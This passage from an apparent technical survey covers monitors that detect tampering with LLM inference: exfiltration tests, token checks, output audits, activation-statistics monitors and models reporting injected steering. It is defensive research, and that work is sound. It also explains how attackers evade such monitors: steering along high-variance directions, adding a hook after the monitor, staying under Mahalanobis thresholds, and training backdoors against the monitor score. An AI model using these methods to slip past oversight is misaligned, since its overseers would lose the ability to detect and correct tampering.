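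*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) builds a running test on the same score. The test accumulates evidence that shortfalls are larger, or that large ones are more frequent, than in honest operation. In tests of this type, the verifier can check the total after every token without raising the false alarm rate. If the alarm level is 1,000, an honest worker has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching it, provided that the model of honest noise is right.

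An attacker can still choose between tokens that are nearly tied. With a 98% match rate, a 500-token answer has about ten positions where an honest machine might have chosen differently. Rinberg and colleagues studied how much stolen data an attacker could hide in such choices. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector cut this to less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic, at a false alarm rate below 1%, which would slow the theft of a model's weights by a factor of more than 200. This is good protection against theft, which takes a huge number of choices, but tampering can succeed with a single choice if "approve" and "reject" happen to be nearly tied.

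### The checks in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used fingerprints together with token checks while training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how outside contributors' machines generated solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted cluster trained the model on them. A contributor who sent text from a smaller model would have corrupted the training data. Trusted validators therefore checked a random part of the submissions, first with TOPLOC and then with two tests of the tokens:

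- An answer has to end with the end-of-text token or reach the maximum length. If it ends with that token, the honest model must have given the token a probability above 0.1.
- The probabilities that the honest model gives to the chosen tokens should cluster near 1. If a small model wrote the text, a second cluster appears near 0.

The first test limits the attack that Shi and colleagues demonstrated, in which one worker cuts answers short. But it also rejects some honest work: if the end-of-text token has a probability of 5% at some position, an honest worker will stop there one time in 20 and fail the test. This is a serious flaw when failing means losing a deposit and being expelled from the network, as it did here. The second test catches a contributor who uses a small model throughout, but it misses a single steered word, which doesn't create a visible cluster.

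Fingerprinting reduced the contributors' throughput by about 1%, and validation typically took less than a minute. Jaghouar and colleagues say that validators can be up to 100 times as fast as the original generation. This speedup is far above the usual estimates for prefill, probably because it compares elapsed times rather than the work each GPU does. The reported results cover speed and the quality of the trained model, but not how many dishonest submissions the checks caught or missed.

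### Who can use these checks

Except in SVIP, the verifier needs the full weights and a machine that can run them. It also needs the complete prompt, including any instructions the provider adds, and for Token-DiFR, the seed and sampling code. It has to set its detection thresholds using honest runs on hardware and software similar to the worker's. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the differences between honest runs in vLLM and Hugging Face were about as large as the effect of an 8-bit cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face out of their main baseline. A verifier that has to accept both programs can't expect to detect such a cache reliably.

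These requirements suit a company that checks its own model on rented or possibly compromised servers. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate verification server on isolated hardware. It can be slower than the servers it checks because it uses prefill and can test a sample of the traffic rather than all of it. Customers of an open model can also run the checks or pay someone they trust to run them, but customers of a closed model have to rely on cryptographic proofs or on TEE audits like those of Jin and colleagues.

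### Tests that see only the output

Customers without access to activations or seeds can still send test prompts and check the replies for signs of another model. These tests collect many replies because one reply provides little evidence. Sun and colleagues trained a text classifier on 90,000 prompts to distinguish Llama 2 13B from six smaller models, but it rejected 36% of genuine texts and accepted 59% of texts from the smaller models.

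- *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the official one by probing the boundary of what the model knows. It needs no weights, so it works for closed models, and an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarm in 16 controls, though with so few controls the true false alarm rate could be as high as 17%.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses services that replace the model for only some requests. The auditor needs the weights but sees only the returned text. The test has to allow for honest differences in temperature, hidden instructions and software, which providers rarely document.
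- *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) asks models for random outputs, uses a small pilot to predict how many queries an audit will take, and estimates the share of requests that go to another model.

These tests have the lowest requirements and give the weakest evidence about activations. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes how a provider that knows the auditor's questions and method could fine-tune a cheap model to pass as an expensive one. Steering is even harder to detect this way, because an operator can avoid steering the auditor's requests.

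## Detecting tampering from activation statistics

A verifier that lacks the compute to recompute anything can still check whether an activation looks like those the model normally produces. A monitor compares each new activation with a summary of activations from trusted runs and raises an alarm if it falls too far outside that summary. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model, and the alarm can come before the customer sees any of the answer. However, the monitor tests only whether an activation is unusual, so it can miss incorrect activations that look normal and raise false alarms on correct ones that don't.

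### Measuring what is normal

The simplest monitors set range limits from the smallest and largest values that each layer produces in trusted runs, and reject or clip any value outside them. These monitors check each value separately, so they don't account for how values vary together.

The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes it as a standard score for finding outliers and adversarial inputs in neural networks. For an activation $x$, it is

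$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average trusted activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how closely each pair of entries moves together. Take an activation with two entries, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

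The points $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$ are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, and both pass a limit of ±3 on each entry. Their Mahalanobis distances differ greatly:

$$d(2,2)=\sqrt{0.8/0.19}\approx 2.1,\qquad d(2,-2)=\sqrt{15.2/0.19}\approx 8.9.$$

If honest activations follow a normal distribution, about one in eight lies farther out than $(2,2)$, but practically none lies as far out as $(2,-2)$.

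For an activation with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred trusted examples. Practical monitors therefore reduce the activation to fewer dimensions first, or ignore most of the correlations.

Another method is to compress the activation, rebuild it and measure the reconstruction error. In the example, a summary that keeps only the position along the diagonal rebuilds $(2,2)$ exactly but turns $(2,-2)$ into $(0,0)$, an error of 2.8. It also rebuilds $(20,20)$ exactly, although that point's Mahalanobis distance is about 20, so this method misses extreme values along a familiar direction. A related test uses sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation with a small number of active features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) counts the features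 that a new input activates but no trusted input activated.

A trained classifier learns from tampered activations as well as honest ones. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, derive the best detector for a known steering vector $v$, assuming that honest activations vary normally. It computes

$$s=v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

and raises an alarm when $s$ is large. Steering with strength $\alpha$ raises the score by $\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ standard deviations. In the two-entry example, adding $(1,-1)$ raises it by 4.5 standard deviations, while adding $(1,1)$ raises it by only 1.0. With a threshold that produces 0.1% false alarms, the detector catches about 92% of the shifts by $(1,-1)$ and 2% of those by $(1,1)$. An attacker therefore does best to steer along directions in which honest activations already vary a lot.

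### Where the monitor has to run

Most designs run the monitor on the same machine as the model, because that is where the activations are. This works for hardware faults, since a faulty multiplier doesn't usually disable the monitor too. But an intruder or operator can switch the monitor off, or alter an activation after the monitor has checked it. In PyTorch, for example, functions called hooks can be attached to a layer to read and replace its output. If the monitor is one hook and the attacker adds another that runs later, the model continues with a vector that the monitor never checked.

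*Your Model Is Leaking* (2026), which studies hooks that smuggle information out through activations, recommends disabling hooks during inference and rerunning some requests on a separate path without them. Disabling hooks stops a supplier whose code depends on them, but an intruder with full control can re-enable them. The paper also recommends Nvidia's confidential mode as protection even when the inference code is compromised, which is too optimistic because the compromised code runs inside the protected environment.

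To guard against a dishonest operator, the monitor has to run in an attested TEE or on a machine that belongs to someone else. In a pipeline, the next worker can test each vector it receives before computing with it. This works for range limits, distances and classifiers that use a single layer, but not for a score that combines all layers, because no worker sees them all and a dishonest one can invent the scores for its own layers. Sending copies of the activations to a separate monitoring server has the same weakness as a fingerprint, since the worker can send copies from an honest run.

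### Range limits against hardware faults

Range limits work well against random bit flips because the most harmful flips produce enormous numbers. In FP16, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit turns 0.5 into 0.5005. A range limit misses this change, but it rarely affects the answer.

Older methods, developed for image models, set their limits by running the model on a large set of examples. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that this took between 5 and 218 hours on an A100 for language models. In a small test without any faults, limits set using other datasets spoiled 1.1% to 1.8% of correct answers. Among runs with an injected fault, a single flipped bit spoiled 0.9% to 3% of answers in unprotected models. Real faults are rare, so limits that spoil 1% of correct answers do far more harm than the faults they guard against.

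FT2 takes its limits from the request itself:

1. While the model produces the first token, FT2 records the smallest and largest values in each protected layer.
2. It doubles these limits, because one token doesn't show the full range. In a test without this extra room, the protection clipped so many normal values that it increased the number of wrong answers.
3. For every later token, it clips values outside the limits to the nearest limit and replaces invalid numbers with zero.

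To save time, the method protects only layers whose output reaches the next matrix multiplication without first passing through a scaling step or activation function, since either would shrink an extreme value. The evaluation covered seven models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in more than 11 million runs, each with one random fault.

| Protection | Wrong answers after a fault |
|---|---|
| Ranger | 2.83% |
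| Global Clipper | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | 0.81% |
| FT2 | 0.25% |

*Averages measured by Sun and colleagues, who had to write their own versions of the three older methods.*

FT2 prevented 93% of the wrong answers that faults caused in unprotected models. It added 3.4% to the running time on average and 8.9% in the worst case.

The method leaves the first token without range limits. The FT2 team considers this harmless because producing that token takes less than 9% of the total time and it is often a filler word such as "the". Huang, Di and Li (2026) disagree in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a computation fault at the first token lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%, while faults at later tokens had no effect. The choice of task explains much of the disagreement, because in a yes-or-no test the first token is the answer. For such tasks, Huang and colleagues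 propose producing the first token twice and comparing the results. This covered 82% of faults and lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.4%, but it could miss faults in a permanently defective processor, which could produce the same error both times.

Limits can also come from mathematics instead of examples. Each entry of a matrix product is the dot product of an activation $x$ and a column $w$ of weights, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

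$$|x\cdot w|\le\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert.$$

In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) recompute the Cauchy-Schwarz limit for every input. The limit is very loose. For an activation vector with norm 64 and a weight column with norm 1, it is 64, but if their directions are unrelated, a typical output entry in 4,096 dimensions has a magnitude of about 1.

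Even so, the limit detected 99% as many faults as the checksum method V-ABFT on four ordinary models. Checking took less than 5% extra time, compared with 6% to 13% for checksums, and neither method raised a false alarm in fault-free runs. The close match partly reflects the checksums' own limitations. Both methods mainly caught flips in the exponent, and Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that V-ABFT's thresholds are loose too. The limit caught only 55% as many faults as the checksums in the part of a model that assigns tokens to experts, where even small errors matter.

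Detection also depends on how many values a fault corrupts. *TrainSDC* (2026) protects training runs with a statistical guard and some recomputation. In Llama 3.2 1B, it detected 43% of faults that corrupted 10 values and 86% of faults that corrupted 100,000. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps on two models.

Range limits offer almost no protection against steering, because a steering vector spread over thousands of entries changes each one only slightly. FT2 has a further weakness, because an attacker who tampers from the first token also influences the limits.

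### Monitors for deliberate changes

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a monitor that covers every layer. For the last token of the prompt, it takes the difference between the outputs of neighbouring layers, subtracts the average difference in trusted runs, divides each entry by its usual standard deviation and records the length of the resulting vector. This gives one score per layer, or 28 to 48 scores in the tested models. The monitor computes the Mahalanobis distance of this short list of scores. With a standard correction for small samples, 200 trusted examples are enough for this step.

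The calculation adds less than 0.1% to running time. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the monitor flagged every prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document or email) written in ordinary text. It flagged 92% to 100% of one well-known type of jailbreak, a prompt that talks a model out of its refusals, and 65% to 99% of another. In tests with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase activates, average false alarm rates were 12.5% to 15.7%, above the 10% that Min and colleagues had aimed for.

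All these attacks act through the prompt or the weights, so the results may not carry over to steering vectors. If an attacker adds a vector after layer 10, it directly affects only one of the differences the monitor takes between neighbouring layers, because it cancels out of the later ones. Its effects on what later layers compute could still change the other scores. The monitor checks only the end of the prompt, so it can't detect steering that starts later.

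Cruder monitors do worse. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), which describes doctored images that make a model generate output endlessly, tested an alarm based only on the average length of the activation vectors. On 50 clean and 50 doctored images, the alarm caught 38% of attacks with a 4% false alarm rate, or 76% with a 36% false alarm rate.

Steered activations can also stay within the normal range. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance to keep steered text coherent, and treats an activation as normal if its distance is below the 95th percentile. The method is meant for developers who steer their own models, but an attacker could use the same rule to stay below a monitor's threshold.

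### Models that report their own steering

A verifier can ask the model whether anything is wrong, which avoids building a separate monitor. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), the production models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials.

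Open models can also detect injected concepts in their own activations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B detected many injections, with no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials respectively. They often named the wrong concept, frequently "apple". This hardly matters for integrity, since the verifier only needs to know that someone has altered the activations.

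*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a model's ability to detect injections to training on human preferences. Before this training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. The finished model detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. Removing its refusal direction raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%, but this is unsuitable when the aim is to protect the model's refusals. Training a single bias vector, which is itself a form of steering, was more practical. It improved detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

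Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to detect injected vectors, using vectors for 500 concepts. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. No model raised a false alarm in this main test, but in a separate test Gemma 2 9B had a false alarm rate of 4% to 6%, depending on where the vector was injected.

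The training vectors were all differences between average activations. The trained detectors worked on vectors from other methods only if these pointed in a similar direction:

| How the vector was made | Cosine with training-type vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
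| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

*Detection of vectors of equal length, as measured by Fonseca Rivera and Africa.*

The last row shows a serious gap. The training taught models not to report random vectors, but Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can make models comply with some harmful requests.

The training also had side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although weakening the trained change by 10% raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. Models that noticed the steering did not resist it. In five models, vectors that pushed towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before the training. Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%.

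It isn't clear that these models detect changes to their activations at all. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injections make small models more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which explains their apparent success at detection. Lindsey checked Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for this bias and didn't find it.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompts as injections. Even when the answer options included a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish one from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be noticing anything irregular. If so, their reports could still be useful for verification, but strange prompts would cause false alarms.

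Self-reports are also easy to falsify because the question and the answer both pass through the worker, which can stop steering when the question arrives or write a reassuring reply itself. Self-reports are better suited to an honest operator who worries that a supplier's steering vector is poisoned.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are tampered with. A detector with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms raises 99 true alarms and

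$$9{,}999{,}900\times0.001\approx10{,}000$$

false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. With a false alarm rate of 12.5%, the lowest average in Min and colleagues' backdoor tests, there would be 1.25 million false alarms.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. To establish that rate, the verifier would need about 300,000 honest requests with no false alarms, far more than the 30 to 100 control trials in the introspection studies.

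If an alarm only triggers a recomputation, the verifier in this example reruns about 10,100 requests, 0.1% of the traffic, and finds 99 of the 100 tampered ones. A random audit of the same size has about a 10% chance of including any. A monitor too unreliable to justify punishing workers can still be a good way to choose what to audit, provided that the attacker hasn't learned to avoid it. Random audits should continue alongside it in case the attacker has.

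### Unusual but honest requests

Activations depend on the input text, so a monitor has to tell unusual computation apart from unusual input. If its trusted examples are English questions, the activations for an Estonian contract or a page of code may fall far outside the usual distribution even when the worker computed them correctly. Min and colleagues found that general instructions didn't work as trusted examples for email or programming tasks, and that each use needed its own set. Their monitor also flagged 27% to 92% of plainly worded harmful requests, depending on the model, although these contained no jailbreak.

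False alarms of this kind are harder to deal with than rounding errors. Repeating the request doesn't help, because the same text produces much the same activations and the same alarm. Customers with ordinary questions may never see an alarm, but others, such as speakers of rare languages, get them repeatedly. If the monitor blocks flagged answers, those customers effectively lose the service. Collecting more varied examples reduces the problem, but widening the range of activations treated as normal also makes tampering easier to hide.

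An alarm doesn't identify its cause either. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) notes that when an audit finds a difference between a model's behaviour and the reference, the difference could come from altered activations, but also from another model version, a new system prompt or different sampling settings. Activation monitors have the same difficulty with new model versions and prompts, so the operator has to collect new trusted examples after each such update.

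### Why there is no soundness bound

Freivalds' test bounds the probability that a wrong matrix product passes, whatever error the attacker chooses. A statistical monitor can't offer such a bound because it has no reference value for the specific request. Suppose a customer asks whether to pay an invoice, and the worker secretly adds "recommend payment" to the prompt before running the unmodified model. The model computes every activation correctly, but from the altered prompt. A monitor that accepts activations from correct runs on ordinary text must accept these too, unless it recomputes the activations for the customer's original prompt.

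A detector with a false alarm rate of $f$ on such ordinary text therefore has a soundness error of at least $1-f$, which is 99.9% for the detector in the base-rate example. This is consistent with that detector's 99% detection rate, which was measured only on the attacks in the test set.

Attackers who optimise against a known detector can often evade it, but Min and colleagues argue that suppressing the signs of an attack in all layers at once is much harder than in one. In their test, the attackers trained backdoors to keep the monitor's score low. Under moderate pressure to evade, no attack got past the monitor. Under the strongest pressure, between 4% and 76.5% of attacks got past it, depending on the backdoor, compared with 35% to 98.5% for a version that watched a single layer.

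Defenders can also replace a monitor once someone has broken it, as *Revisiting JBShield* does with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, or keep the threshold and choice of layers secret. Secrecy helps only if the monitor runs where the attacker can't read it, and the attacker can still learn something about the threshold through repeated attempts. The attacker can also use weaker steering. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa reduced the injection strength in Gemma 2 9B from 2 to below 1, the detection rate fell from over 90% to almost nothing.
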